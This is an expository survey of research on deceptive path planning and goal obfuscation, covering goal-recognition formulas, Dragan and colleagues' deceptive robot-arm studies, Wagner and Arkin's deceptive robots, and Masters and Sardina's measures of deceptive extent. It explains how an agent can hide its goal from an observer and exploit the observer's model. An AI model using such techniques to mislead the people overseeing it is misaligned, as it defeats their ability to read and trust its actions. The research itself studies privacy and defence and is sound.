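# Deceptive path planning and goal obfuscation by planning and learning agents

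## Agents, observers and the inference of goals from movement

Deceptive path planning is the problem of finding a route that hides its destination from an observer for as long as possible. Goal obfuscation is a broader term for hiding a goal, whether or not the behaviour involves travel. Researchers in automated planning, robotics, control theory and reinforcement learning have built agents that do this, mostly with privacy or defence in mind.

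*Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) illustrates the problem with a convoy that escorts a VIP to one of five possible destinations. An observer watches the road and will send an assassin once the destination is clear. The observer sees every move and the convoy must eventually arrive, so no route can hide the destination permanently. The convoy's planner can only choose how late the destination becomes clear and what the observer believes until then. The convoy is the agent, its destination is the real goal, and the other four places are decoy goals. The observer's task, inferring the probability of each candidate goal from the agent's moves, is called goal recognition.

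### Maps, costs and policies

Path planning takes place on a graph whose nodes are locations. Each edge between nodes has a non-negative cost, usually a distance. A path is a sequence of connected nodes, and its cost is the sum of its edge costs. An optimal path from x to y is one with the lowest possible cost, written optc(x, y). Standard search algorithms such as A* find optimal paths quickly.

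On a graph, an agent that takes an edge always arrives at the other end. When the results of actions are uncertain, researchers use a Markov decision process (MDP) instead. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. It also has a reward function, which assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Path planning is the special case in which every action has one certain result and the reward is the negative of the edge cost.

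### Inferring a goal from cost

Older goal-recognition programs compared an agent's actions with a library of plans that someone had to compile first. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) replaced the library with a planner, a program that finds low-cost sequences of actions for any goal. The method assumes that an agent is more likely to follow a low-cost plan than a high-cost one. For each candidate goal, the planner runs twice to find the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions and the lowest-cost plan that does not. The cost difference is the first plan's cost minus the second's. A large difference means that the observed actions are an inefficient way to reach that goal.

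Their example is a walk on an 11-by-11 grid with six candidate goals, A to F, where a straight step has length 1 and a diagonal step √2. The walker takes an indirect route to E. After six steps, a route to A that includes the observed moves would have a total length of about 11.2, against 8.1 without them, a difference of roughly 3.2. For C the difference is only 0.8, so C gets the higher probability. A, B and C are the most probable goals until step 3, C and D after step 7, and E alone after step 11. A version of the method from the year before accepted a goal only if the observed moves lay on an optimal plan for it, and would have rejected all six.

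The method works well on agents that conceal nothing. Ramírez and Geffner tested it in six domains, including parcel delivery, attacks on computer servers and spelling words with blocks. When the program used an optimal planner and was given at least half of the agent's actions, the true goal was among those ranked most probable in every problem. But it was slow, averaging 20 to 35 minutes for each block problem.

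For movement on a map, most of that work turns out to be unnecessary. Masters and Sardina, in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning*, also from 2017, simplified the calculation in two steps. First, the cheapest path that avoids the observations nearly always costs the same as the cheapest path of all, either because the agent has already strayed from every optimal path or because the map offers several equally short ones. So the ordinary optimal cost can stand in for it. Second, the cost of the journey so far is the same whichever goal the agent has in mind, so it drops out when the observer compares goals. With s for the start, g for a goal and n for the agent's current place, this remains:

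costdif(s, g, n) = optc(n, g) − optc(s, g)

This value is how much farther the agent is from the goal now than when it started. It is usually negative for a goal the agent has been approaching, and the lower it is, the more probable the goal.

The first simplification fails in one case, when every optimal path to a goal runs through the observed places. Suppose three goals lie to the north, one of them dead ahead, and the agent walks straight north on a grid without diagonal moves. The original method gives the goal dead ahead a probability of 0.342 and each of the others 0.329, while the simplified method gives all three 0.333. Masters and Sardina built this case by hand because none of their randomly generated problems contained it. On maps of connected rooms, the original method took four to twelve times as long as the version with only the first simplification.

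### From costs to probabilities

A Boltzmann distribution, borrowed from physics, turns the cost differences into probabilities. If the observer has no prior reason to prefer one goal to another, the plain form is

P(g | n) = exp(−β · costdif(s, g, n)) / Σ exp(−β · costdif(s, g′, n))

where the sum runs over all candidate goals g′ and β is a positive constant. Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, derive a formula of the same shape for MDPs.

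In this example, an agent moves on a grid without diagonal moves, each step has a cost of 1, and β is 1. Goal A is two squares west and four north of the start, at a cost of 6. Goal B is four squares east and six north, at a cost of 10. The table gives the calculation for three possible agent positions.

| Agent's place, from the start | Cost to A | costdif, A | Cost to B | costdif, B | P(A) | P(B) |
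| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 north | 3 | −3 | 7 | −3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 north, 1 east | 4 | −2 | 6 | −4 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 3 north, 2 west | 1 | −5 | 9 | −1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

For the second row, the weights are exp(2) = 7.4 for A and exp(4) = 54.6 for B, so the probability of B is 54.6 / 62.0 = 0.88. The agent is still closer to A than to B at that point, but B is far more probable because the step east was progress towards B and in the wrong direction for A.

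The formula does not include the agent's route. Suppose the agent reaches the square in the second row either directly, in four steps, or by visiting the square in the third row first and doubling back, in eight. If we restore the cost of the journey to the formula, the cost differences are 2 for A and 0 for B on the direct route, and 6 for A and 4 for B on the detour. The extra 4 multiplies both weights by exp(−4), a factor that cancels. After the detour, an observer who was 98% sure of A a moment earlier is 88% sure of B, just as if the agent had come directly.

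With Ramírez and Geffner's own formula, this is only approximately true. For each goal, they make the probabilities of the observed actions and of their absence add up to one, so a goal with cost difference x gets the weight exp(−βx) / (1 + exp(−βx)). The common factor no longer cancels completely. In the example, B's probability is 0.81 after the direct route and 0.88 after the detour. Masters and Sardina proved that the goals rank in the same order whether the observer uses the whole journey or only the current place. The ranking is enough to tell which goal is ahead, but a deceiver who cares about the exact probabilities has to know which formula the observer uses.

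The constant β represents how efficient the observer expects the agent to be. At β = 2 the probability of B in the second row rises to 0.98, and at β = 0.5 it falls to 0.73. Savas and colleagues point out that if the observer expects no efficiency at all, all goals stay equally probable whatever the agent does, and no agent can mislead the observer. In that case the agent may as well take the shortest path, because this kind of deception works only on an observer who infers goals from movement.

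Since only the start and the current place matter, an observer can compute the probability of each goal at every node on the map before any agent arrives. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, imagine airport guards using these probabilities to watch only the area where the gate they care about is the most probable destination, instead of following passengers around the terminal. A deceiver can use the same map, because the edge of the area around its real goal limits how close it can get before that goal becomes the most probable one. The last place on its path where the real goal is not yet the most probable is its last deceptive point.

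The method loses some realism because it ignores the route an agent took to its current position. It ranks the possible goals identically for a passenger who walks straight to a gate and one who zigzags past all the others on the way, once they reach the same spot. Masters and Sardina concede that the first passenger arguably deserves a higher probability for that gate. The result also depends on a known starting point and on observations that reveal everything relevant about the agent's state. Both conditions hold for a dot on a map but often fail for other kinds of task.

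### Showing the false and hiding the real

The terms for what a deceiver does to these probabilities come from military studies. Barton Whaley and J. Bowyer Bell divided deception into simulation, which shows something false, and dissimulation, which hides something true. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Are We Deceiving Anyone* (1989) sets out Whaley's three methods for each. A deceiver can hide something real by masking it, repackaging it (a warship made to look like a freighter) or dazzling the enemy with confusing signals. The deceiver can show something false by mimicking a thing that exists, inventing one that does not, or using a decoy. The fictitious army opposite the Pas de Calais in the Second World War, with its fake loading docks and radio traffic, is an example of invention.

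An agent on a map has nothing to camouflage, and an observer has only its movement to interpret, so Masters and Sardina keep just the two main categories, simulation and dissimulation. If A is the real goal in the grid example, an agent three squares north and one east is simulating, because B looks more probable than A. An agent three squares due north is dissimulating, because the observer cannot tell whether the goal is A or B. (Strictly, their definition also counts every simulation as dissimulation, since an observer who believes in a decoy has also failed to identify the real goal.) Researchers in robotics and control often call simulation "exaggeration" and dissimulation "ambiguity".

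The categories used in path planning match the military scheme only loosely. The U.S. Naval Institute article classifies Sherman's march to Atlanta as decoying, a way of showing the false, because Sherman could attack on either side of the railway line and the Southern generals could not tell what he was after. In path planning, keeping two objectives equally plausible would be a clear case of dissimulation, which means hiding the real.

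Researchers measure ambiguity with Shannon's entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the probabilities p of the candidate goals. (The formula in *Deceptive Path-Planning* lacks the minus sign.) Two goals at 0.5 each give 1 bit, the maximum for two goals. At 0.88 and 0.12 the entropy is 0.53 bits, and at 0.98 and 0.02 it is about 0.13. For the convoy, five equally probable destinations would give 2.32 bits. Entropy measures only how unsure the observer is, so it is 0.53 bits whether the goal at 0.88 is the real one or the decoy. A planner that simulates therefore needs a different measure, such as the decoy's lead in probability over the real goal.

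### What the observer expects

All the observers so far have been naive, meaning that they assume the agent pursues its goal efficiently and do not expect deceit. Masters and Sardina state this assumption and defend it for one-off or first encounters, but they expect an observer who meets the same deceiver repeatedly to adapt. Even at a first encounter, a person may be harder to fool than a program that uses the cost formula. If the convoy drives up to a decoy destination and does not stop, a human observer will rule out the decoy at once, while the program will keep ranking it first until the convoy is well on its way to the real destination.

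A strategic observer allows for deceit and chooses its response accordingly. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) explains why this makes the agent's problem harder. The observer may be unaware of the deception, fully aware of it, or somewhere in between, and an aware observer will have its own idea of how the agent deceives. Some recognisers make allowances of this sort. For example, Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, propose one that adjusts its confidence when the agent behaves less efficiently than expected.

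A deceiver has to consider how the observer will act on a false belief, as well as whether the observer will hold it. The U.S. Naval Institute article quotes Dudley Clarke, a British deception planner of the Second World War, on his first attempt, in Abyssinia. General Wavell wanted the Italians to expect an attack from the south and move troops away from the north. The Italians did expect it, but they pulled back in the south and sent what they could spare to the north, where the British meant to attack. From then on Clarke's staff asked generals what they wanted the enemy to do rather than think.

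Most of the research on deceptive agents assumes that the agent knows the observer's method: the list of candidate goals, the costs and the formula. Savas and colleagues call it a standard assumption that the agent knows the observer's cost function, and they assume that it also knows the expected level of efficiency. They suggest learning the cost function from demonstrations where the observer cooperates, but this would be little help against a hostile observer, such as an assassin's controller. Liu and colleagues argue that a policy computed against a model of the observer is optimal only if the model matches the real observer, and they think a match is unlikely. The grid example shows how easily a deception can fail. An agent bound for A that steps one square east fools an observer who reasons from cost differences, but an observer who bets on the nearest goal will still say A.

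## Robots that mislead by how they move, 2005 to 2015

Researchers built misleading drones and robots for about a decade before Masters and Sardina gave deceptive path planning a general formal definition in 2017. The early projects came from control engineering, cognitive science and social robotics, and had no common measure of how well a movement deceives.

### Drones, drawings and a false trail

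*Randomized Path Planning with Deceptive Strategies*, a 2005 paper by the MIT engineers Root, De Mot and Feron, models a military convoy crossing a hostile city as a game. Small drones inspect the convoy's route first, but they fly low enough for people on the ground to see and hear them, so the inspection can reveal the route. The convoy's side wants to hide its route rather than its destination. It picks a route and has to inspect every street on it. The defender has observers on every usable street and estimates how likely each street is to be part of the route. If the probability for the most likely street reaches a certain threshold, the defender sets an ambush there.

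Their answer is to fly over as many as possible of the streets that could carry military vehicles, in random order and random directions. In their smallest example there are two routes of two streets each. If a drone covers all four streets, each route has a probability of 0.5. A defender who needs more certainty than that sets no ambush, and one who needs less has to toss a coin. If the drone can cover only three streets, the defender favours the route that it covered completely, and Root and colleagues put the probabilities at 0.8 and 0.2. When the drone flies the three streets out of order, they put them at 0.7 and 0.3. (These figures are illustrations and come with no derivation.)

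For a 20 km route and two drones, their program cut the real and false routes into pieces, shuffled them and divided them between the drones. In ten seconds it generated 665,811 candidate plans, of which 6,279 met the limits on flight time and on the spacing between drones. It then chose the plan with the weakest correlation between the place and the time of each sighting, because drones that follow a route from end to end reveal it. Two autonomous helicopters flew such a plan over a small test area, but no defender tried to guess the route. Root and colleagues concluded that with enough drones and time, one side can make everything the other sees useless. This is dissimulation, and it requires a lot of flying over streets the convoy will never use.

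In *Recognizing Deception in Trajectories*, Jian, Matsuka and Nickerson (2006) gave 25 graduate students sheets of paper showing a starting point and three circles, one of which was the target. On some sheets, the students drew the route they would normally take. On others, they imagined being watched and drew a route that would reach the target without revealing which circle it was. The normal routes were mostly straight where there were no obstacles, while the deceptive ones wandered widely.

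Three researchers coded the drawings for 38 features, such as a sudden turn or a loop around a decoy. Masters and Sardina later described these features as 38 recognisable strategies, but a single drawing could have many of them. In three of the four layouts, the most common feature was a first move away from the target, which appeared in 72 to 80% of the drawings. Going straight to a decoy first appeared in 61 to 73% of drawings on open sheets, but in 24% on sheets with obstacles.

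Jian and colleagues concluded that an intention to deceive can be detected from the route itself. They did not test whether an observer could sort new drawings into honest and deceptive ones, though they acknowledged that some routes looked blatantly suspicious. *Towards deceptive intention* (Jian, Matsuka and colleagues, 2006), a companion study with 33 people, found that most participants considered avoiding suspicion more important than deceiving. The goal-recognition formulas do not account for suspicion, since they only compare goals with one another. For example, a guard who sees someone circle two buildings and approach a third may not know which one is the target, but will probably stop the person anyway.

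From 2009, two roboticists at Georgia Tech, Wagner and Arkin, worked on the separate problem of when a robot should deceive at all. *Acting Deceptively* (Wagner and Arkin, 2011) uses a definition from biology, in which deception is a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator. Their robot represents a situation as a table of gains and losses for every pair of actions, one by the robot and one by its opponent. From the table it calculates how much the outcomes depend on the other side's action, and how far the two sides' interests agree, from −1 for pure conflict to 1 for full agreement. The robot deceives only if dependence is above 0.49 and agreement is below −0.33. Dependence is 0.5 both in a competitive game and between teammates, but agreement is −1 in the game and 1 between teammates, so the robot deceives only in the game. Of 1,000 tables of random numbers, 19.1% met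 both conditions.

Once the robot has decided to deceive, it chooses a false signal from a fixed list, using a model of how the opponent will react. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek with three corridors, the hider could plant false heat, sounds or tracks, and the seeker had a random set of sensors. The hider escaped in 78% of runs when it knew nothing about the seeker's sensors and in 95% when it knew all about them. It would have escaped in 67% if the seeker had picked a corridor at random.

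Wagner and Arkin then ran 20 trials with two small wheeled robots. Coloured markers stood along the paths to three hiding places. The hider drove towards one place, knocked over markers on the way, and changed course after passing them. The seeker checked which markers were still standing, worked out the most probable hiding place and searched there. It went to the wrong place in 15 of the 20 trials.

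Georgia Tech's press release, *Researchers Give Robots the Capability for Deceptive Behavior*, reported this as a 75% success rate, which is only slightly higher than the two thirds expected if the seeker had guessed at random. The 13 trials in which the hider knocked over the right markers are better evidence that the deception worked. The seeker went the wrong way in all 13, and the probability of that happening by guessing is only about 0.5%. In all five failures, the hider had missed the markers it was aiming for or hit one by accident.

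Arkin also worked with Jaeeun Shim on robots modelled on squirrels. In their 2012 experiment, as Masters and Sardina describe it, the robots visited empty food caches whenever they believed a competitor was watching, and kept their food significantly longer than honest robots did.

### How people would make a robot deceive

The Georgia Tech robots deceive by choosing from a short list of markers to hit or caches to visit. In *Deceptive robot motion*, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) wanted a robot to work out the shape of a misleading movement itself, for an observer who watches the whole movement. The paper is a longer version of their *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion* (2014) and reports seven user studies, including one on repeated deception.

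The method came out of work on making robots' goals easy to infer, so that people could work beside them (Dragan, 2015, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*). A legible robot arm that reaches for the left one of two bottles swings out further to the left than it needs to. The swing results from maximising the probability that an observer will assign to the real goal, rather than from an explicit instruction. If the planner instead maximises the probability that the observer will assign to the other bottle, it produces a deceptive movement.

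In study 1, Dragan and colleagues asked six novices and a senior animation designer to draw deceptive paths for a disc on a screen. Most scenes had two candidate goals and a few had three. The participants also drew the path they would normally expect, which was a straight line for all the novices.

In the two-goal scenes, the novices exaggerated in 67% of cases, sending the disc towards the decoy and turning to the real goal late. Most of these paths passed over the top of the decoy, and many circled it first, which some participants described as hovering. In another 7% of cases, the disc went straight to the decoy, without exaggeration, and then to the real goal. In 14% it switched between the two goals, and in about 5% it kept its course ambiguous for as long as possible. Using Whaley's categories, Dragan and colleagues classed exaggeration as a form of decoying, switching as dazzling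 and ambiguity as masking.

The animator first lined the disc up with the decoy, then moved it straight ahead and turned away at the last moment. He also drew an ambiguous version but thought it less deceptive, because the observer would believe in the wrong goal more briefly and less confidently. Several participants cared about speed as well as the path's shape. Some wanted the disc to dart to the real goal at the end, before anyone could react, and others wanted it to move slowly because slow movement looks undecided.

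### The observer model and the three objectives

The model needs a cost for each movement. Dragan and colleagues use squared speed, added up over time, so the cheapest way to a goal is a straight line at a steady speed, as the novices expected. Let ξ be the whole movement, s its start and q the robot's position at time t. C(ξ, t) is the cost up to that time, and V(q, G) is the lowest possible cost from q to goal G. An observer who has watched until time t gives goal G the probability

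P(G | ξ, t) = (1/Z) · exp(−C(ξ, t) − V(q, G)) / exp(−V(s, G)) · P(G)

where P(G) is the probability before the robot moves and Z makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to one. The cost so far cancels as before, and if all goals start out equally probable, this is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1.

The most deceptive movement is the one that minimises ∫ P(real | ξ, t) dt, the probability of the real goal added up over the whole movement. The strategies from study 1 have objectives of their own:

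- Exaggeration maximises ∫ P(decoy | ξ, t) dt.
- Switching maximises ∫ P(σ(t) | ξ, t) dt, where σ(t) is the goal that the robot should suggest at time t. Dragan and colleagues set it to the decoy in the first and third quarters of the movement and to the real goal in the second and fourth.
- Ambiguity minimises ∫ |P(real | ξ, t) − P(decoy | ξ, t)| dt.

With two goals, the probabilities of the decoy and the real goal add up to one, so exaggeration is the same as minimising the probability of the real goal. Perfect ambiguity holds that probability at 0.5, and switching raises it for half of the time. Exaggeration pushes it towards zero for as long as possible, which leaves the observer confident in the wrong goal rather than unsure. Exaggeration therefore scores best on this measure by definition, and only tests with people could show whether the measure was a good one.

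With three or more goals, the two objectives are no longer equivalent, because a robot can also make the real goal improbable by spreading the observer's belief over several decoys. The robot also has to choose a decoy, and Dragan and colleagues left open the problem of how to choose the best one quickly.

The program finds the movement by functional gradient descent. It starts from the straight path and repeatedly bends it a little in whichever way most improves the objective, until small changes no longer help. It penalises paths that come too close to obstacles, and spreads each local change along the whole path to keep the movement smooth.

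Dragan and colleagues acknowledge that the program tends to smooth away sharp turns and sudden changes of speed, which can be useful for deception. The model also cannot reproduce the animator's trick of lining up with the decoy first, and they list hovering and deliberate pauses as still to be modelled.

Gradient descent can also miss better paths. If the best path passes an obstacle on the left and the program starts with one on the right, every small change towards the better path may make the current one worse, so the program stays on the right. For motion planning in general, Dragan addresses this by learning from earlier tasks which starting paths lead to good results. For deception, Savas and colleagues later compared a version of the method with their own planner, which finds the best path overall. On a grid with obstacles, their planner misled viewers about twice as often.

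### Whether viewers fall for it

In study 2, Dragan and colleagues compared four paths for the disc: a novice's hovering path, the animator's path, the model's path and a straight line. They cut a video of each path at three points and showed each viewer one clip. Viewers, recruited online, said which goal the disc was heading for and how confident they were. This left 234 after they excluded people who failed a control question. Overall, all three deceptive paths misled significantly more people than the straight line.

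The model did about as well as the animator, though the test for equivalence fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). The model's smooth path revealed the goal earlier, and at the last cut 65% of viewers named the right one. The animator's path was less deceptive at the beginning, where viewers thought the disc was veering back towards the real goal. The novice's hovering path hid the goal longer than either of the others.

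Study 3 compared exaggeration, switching and ambiguity, with 313 viewers and six cuts. Exaggeration misled the most people and switching the fewest, and all the differences were significant. The model had predicted that exaggeration would mislead the most people, but ambiguity misled more than expected and switching fewer. The viewers also did not reason quite as the model assumes. Many who watched the ambiguous path were sure that the disc was "clearly" heading for one goal when it was moving straight up the middle, although the formula implies that they should have been completely undecided. A planner that keeps entropy high may therefore leave individual viewers confident, about half of them in the right goal.

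Some viewers of the switching path chose the goal whose side the disc had spent more time on. The formula does not account for this either, because it leaves out the route. Others based their choice on the last movement they saw.

Study 4 used a real robot arm with seven joints, which reached for one of two bottles. Planning the deceptive movement took less than a second. Among 120 online viewers, the deceptive movement misled far more people than the direct reach did. One viewer explained that the first swing "seemed like an inefficient motion" for a robot that wanted the other bottle, which is the kind of reasoning the cost formula is meant to model. When the arm finally turned to the real bottle, some viewers explained the turn away, for instance as an adjustment of the grip. A few guessed correctly from the start, but their reasons were based on mistaken ideas about how the arm worked.

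For study 5, six people reached for objects on a table while a motion-capture system recorded their arms. Three exaggerated their reach towards the decoy object, much as the robot had. One lined up a hand with the decoy first, as the animator had done, and one used the torso more than the arm. The last reached for the decoy in the ordinary way and then turned aside, because in a game an exaggerated reach would make an opponent suspicious. Most participants in the companion study by Jian and colleagues had the same worry, and the model has no term for it.

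### Trust, intelligence and playing again

In study 6, twelve people sat opposite the robot and tried to take the bottle it was reaching for before it got there. They played two practice rounds, in which the arm moved directly to the bottle, and then one round in which it deceived them. They rated the robot on four seven-point scales before and after the deception.

| Rating | Change after the deception | p |
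| --- | --- | --- |
| Good at being an adversary | Up | < 0.001 |
| Trustworthy | Down | < 0.01 |
| Engaging | Up | 0.032 |
| Intelligent | Up by 0.75 | 0.11 |

After a correction for testing four ratings at once, only the changes in the adversary and trust ratings remained significant. In their discussion, Dragan and colleagues still list intelligence among the ratings that rose significantly, but their own figures do not support this. The study also had no comparison group that played a third honest round, so some or all of the changes may have come from playing another round rather than from the deception.

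Seven of the twelve participants thought the robot had deceived them on purpose. Of the other five, two thought a programmer had designed the movement by hand, and three thought the arm had to move that way, for example to stretch out. Ratings changed more among the people who saw intent, but with groups of seven and five this is only weak evidence of a difference. One participant who saw intent trusted the robot as much as before because it had broken no rule. Others agreed that it had followed the rules but trusted it less because they now knew it could trick them.

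Study 7 tested the effect of deceiving the same person repeatedly. When there are only two goals, a person who notices that the robot always exaggerates its motion towards the decoy can work out that the real goal is the other one. Dragan and colleagues treat this as a game in which the robot either lies, by suggesting the decoy, or tells the truth, by moving legibly towards the real goal. The person either trusts the suggestion or bets on the other goal. If the person guesses correctly, they gain 1 point and the robot loses 1. If they guess wrong, they lose 1 point and the robot gains 1.

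If the robot lies with probability x, a person who always trusts it earns 1 − 2x points per round on average, and one who always distrusts it earns 2x − 1. One of these is positive unless x is 0.5, so the robot's best policy is to lie at random half the time. Since nobody expects deception in the first round, Dragan and colleagues had the robot lie then and choose at random between lying and telling the truth afterwards.

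They tested this mixed strategy against constant exaggeration and constant ambiguity over six rounds, with 51 online viewers in three groups. Halfway through each movement, the viewers guessed how it would end, and then they saw the ending. In the first round, exaggeration fooled everyone who saw it, while ambiguity fooled about 40%. By the sixth round, exaggeration was significantly less effective than ambiguity. Over all six rounds, exaggeration and ambiguity did not differ significantly, and the mixed strategy misled more people than either.

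Some of the mixed strategy's advantage probably came from the small number of rounds. The random sequence happened to contain four deceptive rounds and only two honest ones, and viewers trusted the robot throughout. Dragan and colleagues expected that over a much longer series, the mixed strategy would eventually fool people only half the time, no better than the ambiguous strategy. Later researchers have studied observers who learn over many encounters.

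Having only two possible goals is also the worst case for an agent that always feints towards a decoy, because an observer who has learned the habit can rule out the decoy and identify the real goal. If a convoy has five possible destinations, the same observer can rule out only the one it seems to be heading for and still has four to choose from.

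## Measuring how deceptive a path is, from 2017

Dragan and colleagues scored a robot's movement by summing the probability of the real goal from start to finish. That total does not show how close an agent can get to its goal before the observer recognises that goal, which is what matters to the convoy and the assassin. *Deceptive Path-Planning*, by Masters and Sardina, provides measures that show this. It defines a problem as a map with a start and a real goal, a set of candidate goals, and a model of the observer that gives each candidate a probability at every place on the map. Any path to the real goal is a solution, and the measures rank the solutions. Researchers still use this framework, and *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) credits Masters and Sardina with formalising the problem.

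### Steps and paths

A step is truthful if the real goal is more probable at that point than every other candidate. Otherwise the step is deceptive, even if the real goal ties for most probable. This classification doesn't depend on how certain the observer is. If the convoy's real destination has a probability of 0.3 and the other four have 0.175 each, the step is truthful, although an assassin who acted on it would have a 70% chance of going to the wrong place.

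Masters and Sardina then measure deception in three ways:

- Magnitude is how deceptive a single step is. For simulation, it is the probability of the leading decoy minus that of the real goal. For dissimulation, it is the entropy over all the goals.
- Density is 1 divided by the number of truthful steps on the path.
- Extent is how far the agent gets towards its goal before the deception ends for good.

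If all goals start out equally probable, every path begins with a deceptive step, because the goals are tied. Every path also ends with a truthful one, because the observer sees the agent stop. So each path has a last deceptive point, after which all its steps are truthful. A path is strongly deceptive if every step up to that point is deceptive, and weakly deceptive if some earlier steps are truthful.

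The grid from the first section shows how the measures work. Goal A, the real goal, is two squares west and four north of the start, and goal B is four east and six north. The last column gives the agent's progress towards A, which is how much closer it is at the last deceptive point than at the start.

| Route to A | Cost | Truthful steps | Density | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 west, 4 north | 6 | 6 | 1/6 | 0 |
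| 4 north, 2 west | 6 | 2 | 1/2 | 4 |
| 1 west, 1 north, 1 east, 3 north, 2 west | 8 | 4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| To B, then back to A | 18 | 2 | 1/2 | 4 |

The route that starts with four steps north is a shortest path to A, and it is strongly deceptive because its first four steps also lie on a shortest path to B. The 8-step route is weakly deceptive, because its first two steps make A look more likely than B. The trip through B has the same density and extent as the route north but is three times as long. Its deception has greater magnitude, because an observer who sees the agent arrive at B is almost certain that B is the goal, whereas going north only keeps A and B tied.

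*Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) still uses the simulation score, defining its cost for exaggeration as 1 minus the score. Researchers have also used the score for learning agents.

### Why extent counts progress

Counting the steps before the last deceptive point is a poor way to measure how late it comes, as an example from Masters and Sardina shows. One path stops being deceptive at step 312 with 200 steps left, and another stops at step 203 with 10 left. The first path deceives for longer, but its agent must then travel 200 steps with its goal exposed. An agent could also circle a decoy forever, which would delay the last deceptive point without bringing the agent closer to its goal.

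They therefore ignore the length of the path and measure how much of the journey the agent has completed. For a place n, a start s and a goal g, path completion is

pcomp(n, s, g) = optc(s, g) − optc(n, g)

In the example, the agent on the second path is much closer to its goal when the deception ends, however much it wandered beforehand. By contrast, worst-case distinctiveness, an older measure of how far an agent can go on a given map without revealing its goal, counts steps, so its designers had to limit wasted travel to keep it finite.

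Path completion is the negative of the cost difference used in goal recognition. The most probable goal is therefore always the one towards which the agent has made the most progress. A step is truthful when the agent has made more progress towards the real goal than towards any other.

Whether to measure progress depends on what the deceiver needs. Progress suits the convoy, because the distance left after the last deceptive point determines how long the assassin has to get into position. Time would be a better measure for a decoy patrol that only has to keep the guards at the wrong gate for an hour.

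### How close a deceiver can get

There is a limit to extent that no path can beat. Let a be the cost from the start to the real goal, b the cost from the start to a decoy, and c the cost between the two goals. Somewhere on the cheapest route between the goals is a tipping point where they are equally probable. If its cost from the real goal is r, its cost from the decoy is c − r. Equal probabilities mean equal cost differences, so

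r − a = (c − r) − b, which gives r = (c + a − b) / 2

Masters and Sardina call this value β, but it is unrelated to the constant β in the Boltzmann formula. That constant does not affect the result, because only the ranking of the goals matters.

Suppose a = 10, b = 8 and c = 6. Then r = (6 + 10 − 8) / 2 = 4. The tipping point is 4 from the real goal and 2 from the decoy. The cost difference there is 4 − 10 = −6 for the real goal and 2 − 8 = −6 for the decoy, so the two goals tie. One unit closer to the real goal, the differences are −7 and −5, so the real goal leads. The agent's greatest deceptive progress is 10 − 4 = 6.

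No other place within 4 of the real goal can be deceptive either. A place at cost x from the real goal must be at least c − x from the decoy, or there would be a lower-cost route between the goals. If x is less than r, the real goal therefore always has the lower cost difference, so every step within this radius is truthful, whatever the path.

With several decoys, the agent can use whichever gives the smallest radius, because one decoy that ties with the real goal is enough to make a step deceptive. The radius is smaller when the decoy is farther from the start and closer to the real goal. Dragan and colleagues had left open how to choose the best decoy quickly. The formula provides a way to do this for extent, using nine shortest-path calculations and no probabilities when there are five candidate goals.

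In *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, Masters and Sardina work out the two extremes. If the real goal lies on the shortest path to a decoy, the radius is zero, and the agent can reach its goal before the observer has any reason to prefer it. If the two goals lie in opposite directions from the start, the radius is the whole distance, and the agent's first move reveals its goal. In another of their examples, the start is 11 from one goal and 8 from the other, and the goals are 9 apart. The radii are 6 and 3, so the agent can make 5 units of deceptive progress whichever goal is real. For any pair of goals, the deceptive progress is the same whichever is real, because a − r equals (a + b − c) / 2, which doesn't change when the goals are swapped.

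Outside the radius, distance alone doesn't determine whether a goal is the most probable one. On one of the paper's grids, an agent about 10 units from a goal is already most likely to be going there, while an agent only 4 units away in a different direction is more likely to be going somewhere else. On a road network, there may be no junction at the tipping point, in which case the agent has to stop deceiving a little earlier than the formula suggests. If the observer thinks the real goal is more probable from the outset, the radius is larger and may include the start.

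### Four ways to plan the path

Masters and Sardina tested four planning methods that all aim for the tipping point, or for the nearest actual place on the map that is still deceptive:

- Via the decoy: the agent takes the shortest path to the decoy and then the shortest path to the real goal, which leads through the tipping point.
- Direct: the agent takes the shortest path to the tipping point and then goes on to the real goal.
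- Direct with a bias: the search also heads for the tipping point, but treats places closer to the real goal than to the decoy as less promising.
- Pruned: the search discards every truthful place on the way to the tipping point and finds the cheapest path through what remains.

They generated 50 problems on two video game maps, adding three candidate goals at random places in each. They cut every path off at the radius, since all paths are truthful beyond it, and checked whether the step was deceptive at six points along the remaining part. The table gives the percentage of paths that were deceptive.

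| Method | Mean cost | Computing time | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest path | 215.9 | 0.208 | 78 | 68 | 40 | 32 | 22 | 12 |
| Via the decoy | 375.2 | 1.378 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Direct | 245.2 | 1.997 | 92 | 88 | 76 | 72 | 62 | 74 |
| Direct with a bias | 245.6 | 1.924 | 90 | 90 | 72 | 66 | 68 | 70 |
| Pruned | 248.7 | 1,423.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

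The baseline is the shortest path, which makes no attempt at concealment. Even so, 40% of agents taking it had goals that were still hidden halfway to the radius. The path via the decoy was 74% longer than the shortest path and the pruned path was 15% longer, and both were deceptive at every checkpoint. The pruned path was only about 1.4% longer than the direct path, which was truthful at some checkpoints in many of the problems.

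The drawback of pruning is that it takes about 700 times as long to compute as the direct method. Masters and Sardina's program calculated the probabilities at each place as the search reached it. A program that already had these probabilities could discard truthful places almost instantly.

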